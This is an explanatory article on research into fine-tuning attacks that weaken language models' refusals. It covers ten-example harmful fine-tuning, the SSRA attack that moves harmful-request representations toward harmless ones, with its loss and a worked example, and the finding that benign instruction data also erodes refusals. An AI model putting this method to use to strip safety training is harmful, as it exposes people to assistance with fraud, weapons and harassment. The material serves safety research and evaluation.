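# Self-supervised fine-tuning attacks that degrade safety without harmful training responses

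## What does it mean to attack safety training without harmful answers?

Chat models are large language models that developers train to answer questions and follow instructions, but to refuse requests for help with things like fraud, weapons or harassment. Training a model to refuse such requests is usually called safety alignment. It can be undone by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. The best-known method is to fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. Since 2023, researchers have found that refusals can also weaken when no training example contains a harmful answer. In a self-supervised attack, the training signal comes from the model itself, for instance from the internal numbers with which it encodes a request, so nobody has to write or collect answers. Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data can also weaken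 refusals, even when no one intends an attack.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, most of it from the internet. Some of that text is harmful, and the model learns from it too, as Gong, Ran and colleagues note in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (2025). Developers later teach the model to refuse, most simply by training it on a set of ordinary instructions and responses that also includes some harmful requests, each answered with a polite refusal. Citing earlier experiments, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that when refusals make up only about 5% of the training pairs, the model responds safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

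Developers often add training on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to score answers as those people would, and the chat model then trains to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without the scoring model. Too much safety training also makes a model refuse harmless requests, a problem *RISA* (2026) covers in its overview of these methods.

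Developers no longer aim only for refusal. OpenAI traditionally trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, according to Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Since GPT-5, it has trained them to give as much help as it considers safe, according to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*. Most research on fine-tuning attacks concerns models trained the older way.

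Demonstrations and preference training do not delete what the model knows. Gong and colleagues say that alignment leaves the harmful knowledge in place and teaches the model to hold back from using it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work to make the related point that alignment mostly changes how an answer begins. An attacker therefore only needs to make refusal less likely, without teaching the model anything about weapons or fraud.

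### What fine-tuning changes

The standard method is supervised fine-tuning, which uses a set of *n* instructions, each with a target response. Write *I* for an instruction, *R* for its response and θ for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training then looks for weights that make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(R_i \mid I_i)$$

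Here *p* is the probability that the model would produce exactly that response to that instruction. A model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the loss is a sum over tokens. A target token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Minimizing the loss makes the target responses more probable, and the effect is strongest where the model would otherwise have written something else.

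Training on a refusal makes the model more likely to refuse, and training on a compliant answer with the same formula makes it less likely to. The formula has no term for safety. Because the model uses the same weights for every request, the change can also affect requests outside the training set. This is how a modest number of example refusals can teach a model to refuse in general, and why a small amount of later training can do so much damage.

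LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model while leaving its original weights fixed. It trains small corrections, each the product of two narrow matrices, and adds them to some of the model's large matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the original. Training fewer numbers does not make fine-tuning safer. When Gong and colleagues fine-tuned three models on harmful data, LoRA in some cases removed refusals as effectively as training all the weights.

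A training objective can also act directly on a model's internal representations, in which case it needs no target answer. A representation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces at each position to encode the text read so far. Harmful and harmless requests tend to produce different representations. Cao and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the representations of eight aligned chat models and could tell the two kinds of request apart with a score of at least 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of that success came from the harmful and harmless requests being drawn from different collections. On requests from collections the classifiers had never seen, the score fell to between 0.83 and 0.96, which is still far better than chance.

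### The point of comparison: ten harmful examples in 2023

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports the result against which researchers measure everything else. The team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which cost less than $0.20. They then tested it on 330 other harmful instructions from 11 categories, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average rating rose from 1.13 to 4.75, and the share of answers rated 5 rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat was somewhat more resistant. Training on ten examples raised its share of answers rated 5 from 0.3% to 50.0%, and training on a hundred raised it to 80.0%.

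These numbers are dated, since they describe a 2023 model on a 2023 service. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about the problem before they published, and after the first studies of this kind, large providers including OpenAI and Google adopted filters to keep harmful examples out of customers' training data, according to the survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*. But the experiment also exposed a lasting imbalance between safety training, which uses thousands or even millions of examples, and the attack, which undid much of it with ten. Qi and colleagues took this as a sign that alignment had changed the models only near the surface.

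### Three ways to leave out the harmful answers

A filter for harmful answers can only catch data that contain them. Studies avoid using such answers in three quite different ways, which people often confuse.

One approach is to train on harmful requests without answers. The Self-Supervised Representation Attack (SSRA) of Gong and colleagues uses such requests and makes the model's internal representations of them resemble those of harmless ones. A question about how to commit a crime contains no instructions for committing it, so the training set doesn't teach readers anything dangerous. The dataset still isn't harmless, and its subject matter would be obvious to anyone who read it.

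In benign fine-tuning, both the requests and the answers are harmless. The data might be general instructions or school mathematics problems. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the loss given above, not self-supervised training, because a person or another model wrote the answers. Huang and colleagues treat it as the limiting case of harmful fine-tuning, in which the harmful share of the data falls to zero. It is included here because it can also weaken refusals, though Qi and colleagues found that it did less damage than fine-tuning on harmful examples.

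Self-training is harder to classify because the model generates its own training text, and whether that text is harmful depends on the prompts and the model's responses. If a model trains on its own solutions to mathematics problems, the training data may contain nothing harmful. But a model that already complies with some harmful requests, and is given more of them, could write harmful answers and then learn from them, even though nobody supplied those answers. The survey by Huang and colleagues includes one study from September 2025 in which models generated their own training data while working in an environment built for AI agents, and became less safe.

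### Attacks, accidents and jailbreaks

An attack in this sense often involves no deliberate attacker. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes an aligned model into a tutor for high school students. The company trusts the original safety training and takes no further precautions. If fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals without the company noticing, the tutor may produce harmful material far outside its subject, and the company may be liable for it. A deliberate attacker wants this loss of refusals and chooses the data or the training objective to cause it. Huang and colleagues consider unintentional cases more common among customers of fine-tuning services, although they mainly have in mind customers who fail to notice harmful examples in their data.

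Fine-tuning on harmless data can damage a model's safety by accident, and Qi and colleagues warned in 2023 that someone who knew this could look for the harmless datasets that cause the most damage. The same dataset could then come from a careless company or a determined attacker, and its contents would not show which. SSRA is more clearly deliberate, because it is hard to see how anyone would collect harmful requests and train a model to encode them as harmless ones by mistake.

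Fine-tuning also differs from a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get past a model's refusals. A jailbreak leaves the weights alone, so the model is as safe as before for the next user. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model may afterward answer plainly worded harmful requests from anyone who has access to it. Gong and colleagues consider fine-tuning the greater risk for that reason.

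Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested 37 jailbreaks in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and found that the ones best at preventing refusals also tended to make the answers worse. In the same study, a model that its makers had fine-tuned to remove its safety training often gave detailed, high-quality answers to harmful requests. Changing a model's weights sometimes lowers the quality of its answers, but it doesn't have to.

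### How researchers measure the damage

The most common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. For *n* requests *q* with answers *y*,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(q_i, y_i)$$

where *J* is 1 if a judge counts the answer as a success and 0 if not. Almost everything depends on the judge. The crudest kind searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any answer without them as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, applied several judges to the same jailbreaks. One method, which translates requests into languages with little training data, had an ASR of 96.0% by phrase matching and 2.7% by a stricter judge that asked whether the answer was specific and convincing. For one of the three models they looked at the 50 selected answers, and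 31 simply translated the request back into English.

The number of attempts also affects the result. If each attempt at a request has an independent 1% chance of success, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success. The ASR before the attack matters too. The three models that Gong and colleagues studied started at 2%, 40% and 64%, so a final ASR of 70% would be an increase of 68 percentage points for the first but only 6 for the third.

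A harm score rates how harmful an answer is. On the scale that Qi and colleagues used, a 2 might be a warning or some general information, while a 4 contains prohibited material but doesn't fully give the user what they wanted. This catches cases that phrase matching gets wrong. When they asked a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, it wrote one that reviewed the evidence and concluded there was no link. Phrase matching counted that as a successful attack, but the GPT-4 judge gave it a 1. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) includes a similar example, a bomb-making "tutorial" that recommends essential oils for fragrance. It also includes an example of the opposite problem, an answer that opens with a refusal and then provides the harmful content.

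Such cases are common enough to distort results. Souly and colleagues had people rate 1,361 answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that phrase matching overstated success by an average of 0.48. Their own score is zero for any refusal and otherwise depends on how specific and convincing the answer is. Its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, leaving an average error of 0.01. Papers don't name these measures consistently. Huang and colleagues point out that some use "harmful score" for the share of flagged answers, which others call ASR, so it is worth checking the definition before comparing two papers.

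Utility, the third measure, is how well the model still does ordinary tasks. Gong and colleagues average its accuracy on three standard tests of sentence completion, common-sense questions and elementary science. Providers of fine-tuning services care more about the task the customer was training for. Both kinds of test are meant to detect a model that has stopped refusing because training has broken it. Cao and colleagues address this problem by sorting answers into refusals, deflections, compliance and incoherent text.

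Good utility does not prove that a model's harmful answers are correct, and their correctness is hard to check directly. To get around this, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbroke them. The models answered, but their accuracy fell by as much as 92%. That figure is for jailbreaks, so it is weak evidence of how much accuracy a fine-tuned model would lose.

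How much fine-tuning reduces a model's accuracy on ordinary tasks depends on the training method. Gong and colleagues trained the same Llama model on the same ten harmful examples in different ways. LoRA raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 89 percentage points and lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by about 1 point. Another method that takes little compute raised the ASR by 55 points and lowered accuracy by 11.

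## How can a model be trained to comply without seeing a harmful answer?

The training sets in that comparison all contained harmful answers, but SSRA, which Gong and colleagues introduced in the same study, uses none. It trains the model to encode harmful requests as if they were harmless, so the model tends to respond to them as it would to any other question.

### A difference the model already computes

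SSRA depends on an aligned model encoding harmful and harmless requests differently. Gong and colleagues describe the two groups as linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary through the space of representations separates nearly all the harmful requests from nearly all the harmless ones. They rely partly on *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector* (2024), in which Xu, Huang and colleagues fitted a linear classifier at each layer of several models. In two aligned models, Llama-2 and Vicuna, the classifiers' accuracy on new requests passed 95% by the 10th or 11th layer and 98% in the last layers. Accuracy was much lower in Alpaca, which had no safety alignment. Cao and colleagues could still detect the difference between harmful and harmless requests in all 138 fine-tuned versions of the eight chat models they studied.

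A classifier like this shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when refusing requests. SSRA in effect tests whether the model does use it. If refusals depend on where a request falls in this space, moving harmful requests to the harmless side should make the refusals stop.

### The training objective

θ denotes the original model's weights, and θ′ denotes the weights during training, which start equal to θ. Gong and colleagues represent each request as a single vector, by default the last layer's output at the last token, by which point the model has read the whole request.

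Before training starts, the attacker runs *m* harmless requests through the original model and stores their representations, *o*₁ to *o*ₘ. These stay fixed. During training, the model with weights θ′ encodes the same harmless requests as *h*₁ to *h*ₘ, and *n* harmful requests as *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. Training changes the weights to reduce this loss:

$$L_{\text{SSRA}}(\theta') = L_{\text{mis}} + \lambda L_{\text{ut}}$$

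$$L_{\text{mis}} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} d(x_i, o_j) \qquad L_{\text{ut}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} d(h_j, o_j)$$

Here *d* is a measure of the distance between two vectors, and λ is a number that sets how much the utility term counts.

The misalignment term, *L*<sub>mis</sub>, is the average distance between the representation of every harmful request and every harmless representation stored from the original model. Reducing it pulls the harmful requests toward the harmless ones. The utility term, *L*<sub>ut</sub>, is the average distance between each harmless request's current representation and its own stored one. Reducing it keeps the harmless requests where they were, so that the model handles ordinary questions as before.

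The SSRA loss uses vectors that the original model computed as its targets. Unlike the loss for supervised fine-tuning, it contains no response, and the model doesn't have to write anything during training. Someone still has to sort the requests into harmful and harmless. In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote both kinds of request. Of the harmful ones, the team kept only those that the model under attack also treated as harmful.

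### A worked example

Real representations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show what the loss does. Suppose the original model places two harmless requests at (1, 0) and (3, 0), and a harmful one at (2, 4). Let *d* be the mean squared error, which squares the difference in each coordinate and averages the results.

The harmful point differs from (1, 0) by 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second, so the distance is (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5. Its distance from (3, 0) is the same, so the misalignment term is also 8.5. If training moves the harmful request to (2, 1), both distances fall to (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and so does the term. The term reaches its minimum of 0.5 at (2, 0), and it can't reach zero because one point can't coincide with two different points.

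The position (2, 0) is the average of the two harmless points, and this is no accident. Write μ for the average of the stored harmless representations and *k* for the number of coordinates. For any harmful request at *x*,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\lVert x-o_j\rVert^2}{k} = \frac{\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}{k} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\lVert o_j-\mu\rVert^2}{k}$$

The last part measures how spread out the harmless requests are. It stays at 0.5 in the example because the stored vectors are fixed, so training can reduce only the distance between *x* and μ.

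The same holds for every harmful request. Questions about fraud and weapons are pulled toward the same point, so harmful requests collapse toward a typical harmless request instead of spreading out among the harmless ones. With mean squared error, this typical request is an average, which may not match any question a person would ask.

Gong and colleagues also tried a variant that sums absolute differences instead of squared ones. The best position is then the median of the harmless requests in each coordinate, so the pull is still toward the middle of the harmless group. In the example, any point on the line between (1, 0) and (3, 0) would do equally well.

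The example also shows why the loss needs the utility term. The model uses the same weights for all requests, so a change that moves the harmful request may also move the harmless ones. Suppose training shifts everything down by 4. The harmful request moves to (2, 0), and the misalignment term reaches its minimum of 0.5 because it only compares harmful requests with the stored points. But the harmless requests are now at (1, −4) and (3, −4), away from where the original model put them, and the model's answers to ordinary questions may get worse. The distance for each harmless request is (0 + 16)/2 = 8, so the utility term is 8 and the total loss is 0.5 + 8λ. If only the harmful request had moved, the total would be 0.5.

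### Why the answers can still be about the request

The model can still give different answers to harmful requests even if training makes them all look alike. This may be partly because training stops well before the requests become indistinguishable. The rest of the explanation is probably how these models generate text. At the last position before an answer, the final layer's vector only sets the probabilities of the answer's first token. To write later tokens, the model uses what its lower layers computed for each word of the request, and the loss doesn't act on those vectors directly.

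On this account, SSRA mainly changes how the answer starts. The model begins as it would with a harmless question, then continues with the actual request still available to it. That would fit the earlier finding that safety alignment mostly affects the opening of an answer. The account is a conjecture, though. Gong and colleagues describe their work as primarily empirical and don't trace how the trained models produce their answers.

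Whatever the mechanism, SSRA can only release harmful knowledge that the model already had, because the training data contain none.

### Results on Llama-2-7B

Gong and colleagues tested SSRA on six open-weight models. Their main experiments used Llama-2-7B, which Meta had aligned with both example answers and human preferences; Beaver-7B, whose safety training used only preferences; and Mistral-7B, whose safety training used only examples. They later added Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B to see whether the results held for a larger model and for other designs.

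To measure the ASR, they mostly used 50 questions from the StrongREJECT collection by Souly and colleagues. They asked the questions plainly, without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation), and a separate classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. Because training involves chance, they ran each attack three times and averaged the results. Each ASR after an attack is therefore based on 150 answers to only 50 different questions.

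Llama-2-7B was the most cautious of the three main models, with an ASR of 2% before the attack. SSRA raised it to as much as 78.7%, or 118 harmful answers out of 150. The variant with absolute differences reached 83.3%, or seven more harmful answers, while average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 68.5% to 67.4%. Gong and colleagues conclude that the choice of distance measure matters little, and the seven-answer difference doesn't contradict that.

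Both figures are the highest ASR the team found after trying 24 combinations of list sizes for each version, with at most 50 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The number of requests affected the outcome, and the team used the same 50 questions to choose the best combination and to report its ASR. This favors lucky results, so the ASR would probably be somewhat lower on new questions. Luck could account for a few percentage points, but hardly for a rise from 2% to around 80%.

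Gong and colleagues report that SSRA also made Beaver and Mistral substantially more harmful, though they show these results in charts and give no exact figures in the text. Their ASR had less room to rise because both models started much higher than Llama.

### How it compares with harmful fine-tuning

The three models the team added later provide the clearest comparison. The table gives the changes in ASR and in accuracy on ordinary tasks, in percentage points.

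| Model | ASR before | ASR change, SSRA | ASR change, harmful fine-tuning | Accuracy change, SSRA | Accuracy change, harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 2.0% | +80.7 | +87.3 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.0% | +62.0 | +80.0 | −2.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 30.0% | +39.3 | +50.0 | +0.2 | +0.3 |

Leaving out the harmful answers made the attack weaker on all three models, but SSRA still had about 92% of the effect of harmful fine-tuning on Llama-2-13B and a little under 80% on the other two. Neither attack reduced accuracy much.

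The direction of the gaps is more certain than their size. With an ASR near 80%, a random sample of 50 questions has a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points. The 6.6-point gap on Llama-2-13B could easily be chance, especially as repeated runs of harmful fine-tuning on that model varied by about 5 points. The 18-point gap on Llama-3-8B corresponds to nine of the 50 questions, and the repeated runs on that model hardly varied, so that gap is harder to attribute to chance.

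Gong and colleagues also combine ASR and accuracy into a single score, ASR<sup>0.3</sup> × accuracy<sup>0.7</sup>, which gives accuracy more weight. The two attacks look closer on this score than they are. On Llama-3-8B, the 18-point gap in ASR shrinks to about 5 points. The score suits an attacker who cares a great deal about keeping the model useful, but the separate figures are better for judging how many refusals are left.

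Fine-tuning on harmful answers can be more or less effective than SSRA, depending on the examples used. The ten examples that raised Llama-2-7B's ASR by 89 points came from one collection. With the same training method, ten examples from a second collection raised ASR by only 6 points, and a hundred raised it by 73. SSRA's best result, a rise of about 77 points, is higher than both results from the second collection. Gong and colleagues attribute the difference between the collections to how harmful the requests in each were.

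SSRA also compares well with model editing, a technique for changing particular facts stored in a model's weights. The team used model editing to replace refusals with harmful answers. This raised the ASR by 62.7 points on Llama-2-13B and 48.7 points on Llama-3-8B, less than SSRA did on either model. On Qwen-2-7B, it raised the ASR by 44.0 points, slightly more than SSRA did.

It is not known why training on harmful answers helps. It may help because the model learns from a complete compliant response, while SSRA acts at a single position and leaves the rest of the response to the model. A model attacked with SSRA might therefore start to comply and then refuse a sentence later. The published results can't confirm this because they include the number of harmful answers but not how the other attempts failed.

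### What happens without the utility term

To test whether the utility term is necessary, Gong and colleagues set λ to zero, which removed the loss's only constraint on harmless requests. The attack still broke the models' refusals, but Llama and Beaver lost more accuracy on ordinary tasks than they did with the full loss, as one would expect from the worked example.

The runs without the utility term also differed from the others in how long or how fast the models trained, so some of the extra loss of accuracy may come from those changes. It is still fair to conclude that the utility term isn't needed to remove refusals. The term is meant to keep the model useful to the attacker, and the experiment suggests, but doesn't prove, that it helps.

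### How far the measurements can be trusted

The 50 questions are a balanced selection from 346, and they don't always give the same result as the full set. Before any attack, Llama-2-7B had an ASR of 2.0% on the small set and 1.2% on the full one. The figures were 40.0% and 33.5% for Beaver, and 64.0% and 78.0% for Mistral. Mistral's 14-point gap is larger than some of the differences between attacks.

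The classifier is another source of error. When people judged the answers to the same 50 questions, their ASR matched the classifier's for Llama but was higher for Beaver (44% instead of 40%) and Mistral (76% instead of 64%). The classifier therefore undercounted harmful answers from those two models. Gong and colleagues report both checks only for the original models, so it is unclear whether the classifier is equally reliable after SSRA, when a model's answers may be unusual.

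The study also doesn't score how harmful the model's answers are. This matters more for SSRA than for harmful fine-tuning, because SSRA never shows the model a detailed harmful answer. The accuracy tests don't substitute for a harm score, and the team used only a tenth of each test.

None of this casts much doubt on the main result. Refusals in Llama-2-7B went from nearly universal to rare, and no plausible error in the questions or the classifier could explain so large a change. The evidence is much weaker on finer points, such as how much less effective SSRA is than harmful fine-tuning or exactly how much it reduces accuracy.

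### What the attack still requires

SSRA still needs harmful requests, because the misalignment term has nothing to act on without them. In the experiments, a few dozen were enough.

The attacker also needs the model's weights, because the attack involves reading vectors from inside the model to compute a loss, then training the model to minimize it. Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service normally can't do either, since they upload pairs of requests and responses and the provider runs its own training method on them. Gong and colleagues therefore list SSRA as impossible against closed models. They propose that providers use the same idea in reverse, as a defense that moves the vectors for harmful requests back to where the original model had them. They also found that some methods for removing harmful knowledge before release made models harder to attack with SSRA.

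### Replications and newer models

The only outside check of SSRA found so far took place when the paper was published. Gong and colleagues presented their work in February 2025 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, where authors can submit their code for a committee to run. The paper earned all three available badges, including "Reproduced", according to secartifacts, a website that lists the outcomes.

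That badge means the committee obtained the main results, within an allowed tolerance, using the authors' materials. The symposium (NDSS) accepts scaled-down versions of long experiments, and Gong and colleagues submitted one limited to Llama-2-7B, with the list sizes that had produced the 83.3%. The check makes a simple mistake or an invented number unlikely. It doesn't show that another team could get the same result with its own code, questions and judge, or on another model.

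All six models date from 2023 or 2024, and SSRA appears not to have been tested on any model from 2025 or 2026. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which none of the six does. This gives them more opportunity to recognize a harmful request after they start writing, so an attack that acts only on the representation of the request might work less well on them. But it might work just as well if the model starts its reasoning by treating the request as ordinary.

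Work on related attacks gives some indirect evidence of how newer models might respond to SSRA. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks, not including SSRA, on 21 open-weight models, some from the newer Qwen3 family. For every model, at least one attack pushed the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1, above 0.74 while the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. These newer models are clearly not immune to changes in their weights or representations, but the result doesn't show how they would respond to SSRA.

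*Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* (Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob, 2026) describes the method most similar to SSRA. It shifts the representations of harmful requests toward those of harmless ones at inference time, without any training, and it also made Llama and Qwen-2.5 models comply. This supports the idea that refusal depends on where a request falls in the model's representation space, but it doesn't replicate SSRA because the attack is different.

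## Does ordinary harmless training data weaken refusals?

SSRA needs harmful requests but not harmful answers. Most companies fine-tune on data that contain neither, yet such data can also weaken refusals. The size of the effect depends on the data, the model and the training method, and partly on chance.

### The 2023 finding

Qi and colleagues tested harmless data as well as harmful examples. They used two popular collections of typical chatbot requests with answers, such as requests for summaries, explanations and lists of ideas. Alpaca has about 50,000 examples, with answers generated by an OpenAI model, and Dolly has about 15,000, written by employees of the software company Databricks. The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on each collection for one pass, then gave them the same 330 harmful instructions as before.

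After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully compliant answers (a harm score of 5) to 31.8% of the harmful instructions, up from 5.5%. After Dolly, the share was 23.9%, up from 4.5%. Llama-2 rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly. A version of Llama-2 connected to an image encoder and trained on harmless questions about pictures reached 18.8%. These rates are well below those after training on ten harmful examples, which were 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50.0% for Llama-2. But Alpaca was not chosen to cause harm, and it still made GPT-3.5 Turbo almost six times as likely to comply fully.

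The loss of safety was uneven across topics, so a modest average can include a large loss on one topic. In every run on harmless data, the models were especially vulnerable on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues suspected that the original safety training had covered these topics less thoroughly, though they also thought the cause might be the pretraining data.

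### What happens to newer models

The best evidence on newer models comes from Cao and colleagues (November 2026), who fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. One is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

They used five datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (programming tasks) contain instructions, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. Every run used 1,600 examples, so the size of a dataset can't explain its effect. The team trained each model on each dataset three times with LoRA, changing only the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. This produced 120 fine-tuned models. They made another 18 by training all the weights of two of the original models on the three instruction datasets.

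Each model then answered 288 harmful requests. Two language models from different developers judged the answers, and only answers labelled as compliance counted. The judges agreed on 98.7% of the answers from the seven main models and their LoRA versions. But no person checked the labels, and the judges could share a bias.

Cao and colleagues count refusals as weakened if fine-tuning raised compliance by at least 10 percentage points. By that standard, refusals weakened in 84 of the 138 models. This total depends on which datasets they chose, so the breakdown by type of training data is more informative. Refusals weakened in 81 of the 90 models trained on instructions, but in only 3 of the 48 trained on mathematics or medical questions.

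The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with before and after LoRA fine-tuning. Ranges give the lowest and highest results from the three seeds.

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 34–59 | 34–58 | 36–43 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 25–26 | 25–32 | 23–34 | 3 | 1–4 |
| Ministral-8B | 24 | 64–68 | 46–52 | 77–92 | 22–25 | 23–28 |
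| Gemma-3-12B | 7 | 18–24 | 10–18 | 14–15 | 5–6 | 2–4 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1 | 19–29 | 29–48 | 7–12 | 24–36 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 16–24 | 11–19 | 10–36 | 1–2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 13–22 | 16–22 | 14–17 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 1 | 17–22 | 11–17 | 18–20 | 1–2 | 0–3 |

Among the seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The median increases in compliance were 22, 22 and 15 points. The other nine runs on these instruction datasets also raised compliance, by 2 to 10 points. Code-Alpaca's effect is perhaps the least expected, since programming tasks have little to do with most harmful requests. It also produced the highest compliance rate in the table, 92% for Ministral-8B, although that model already complied most often before fine-tuning.

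Training on mathematics and medical questions usually changed compliance by only a few points, and sometimes lowered it. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where GSM8K raised compliance from 1% to between 24% and 36%, about as much as the instruction datasets did. The reason is unclear, but the result may not be an anomaly, because an earlier study found that GSM8K weakened refusals in Llama-2-7b-Chat. A company that trains a mathematics tutor therefore runs a lower risk than one that trains a general assistant, but it can't assume that mathematics data is safe.

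Among the three Qwen3 models that aren't mixtures of experts, the largest model's refusals weakened least after training on Alpaca, but it still went from 2% to as much as 22%.

Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA on the same instruction data. Compliance reached 54% to 84% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 34% to 59% for LoRA, and 41% to 71% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 23% to 34%. With harmful examples, LoRA can remove refusals about as well as full fine-tuning, so its advantage may be limited to harmless data. The comparison is also not quite fair, because each method had its own training settings. The answers after full fine-tuning were less fluent, and the judges agreed on fewer of them (93.3%).

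Refusals weakened early in training. Cao and colleagues tested some of the LoRA models partway through, and in the runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance had typically risen by 9 points after 200 examples and by 18 after 400. The final increase was 22 points. A customer could therefore cause most of the damage with only a few hundred harmless examples.

These percentages don't measure how dangerous the answers were. A partial answer counted as compliance even if it came with a warning, and the models could write only about 100 words. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, one version of Llama-3.1-8B began to plan a bank robbery when asked, but its list of tools that collect email addresses also counted as unsafe. The study is good evidence that the models refused less often, but much weaker evidence about how useful their answers would be to a criminal.

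### How much depends on chance and on the test

Compliance rates for the same model and dataset typically differed by about 5 points across the three seeds. The widest gap was 26 points, for Qwen3-14B after Code-Alpaca, where the three runs ended at 10%, 13% and 36%. The models always chose the most probable next token when answering, so this variation came from training, not from random sampling during the test. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, only some seeds crossed the 10-point threshold. Full fine-tuning varied even more. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 54% of harmful requests after one run on Dolly and 84% after another.

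A researcher who trained only one model could therefore wrongly conclude either that harmless data weakens refusals or that it doesn't. A company that tests one fine-tuned model, finds it safe, and later repeats the training without retesting could wrongly assume that the new model is also safe.

Test results also vary when a model chooses its words partly at random, as chatbots usually do. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined 150 checkpoints (saved copies of a model at different points in training) from two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. When they ran the same test of 440 harmful requests several times, the results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. For example, when asked for an insult aimed at Asian students, the same fine-tuned Llama scolded the user in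 one run and wrote the insult in another.

Compliance also varied across seeds, with Llama's rate ranging from 73% to 82% after four passes through Dolly. Sampling words more randomly raised Llama's average rate but had no clear effect on Mistral's.

Fraser and colleagues still found that fine-tuning on either Alpaca or Dolly made both models substantially less safe. They used versions of the datasets without safety-related questions, so a few stray harmful answers are unlikely to be the cause. The inconsistency is therefore more about how much damage occurs than whether it occurs. Their absolute figures need some caution because they describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the names they give belong to the versions released before chat training, which were less safe to begin with.

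Studies also disagree about whether longer training weakens refusals further. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo fully complied with 31.8% of harmful requests after one pass through Alpaca, but only 23.0% after five. They suggested that too much training had made the model worse at answering requests in general, including harmful ones. Fraser and colleagues found that compliance either kept rising with more training or stayed at its new, higher level.

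The measured harm depends on the judge here as much as it does for jailbreaks. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned for one epoch on Alpaca, phrase matching gave an attack success rate of 44.6%, while the GPT-4 judge gave 31.8% of answers the maximum harmfulness score. Three content moderation tools flagged fewer than 2% of the same answers. Those tools mainly look for toxic or explicit language, so they can miss politely worded advice on committing fraud.

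Hosted models are harder to study because the provider controls much of the process. When Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's service, the model became safer on average, though it occasionally wrote insults and threats of a kind they had not seen from the original. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards, and the service's log listed a safety evaluation before the new model became available. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the data alone would have done, but it does show that the 2023 figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo are a poor guide to later hosted models.

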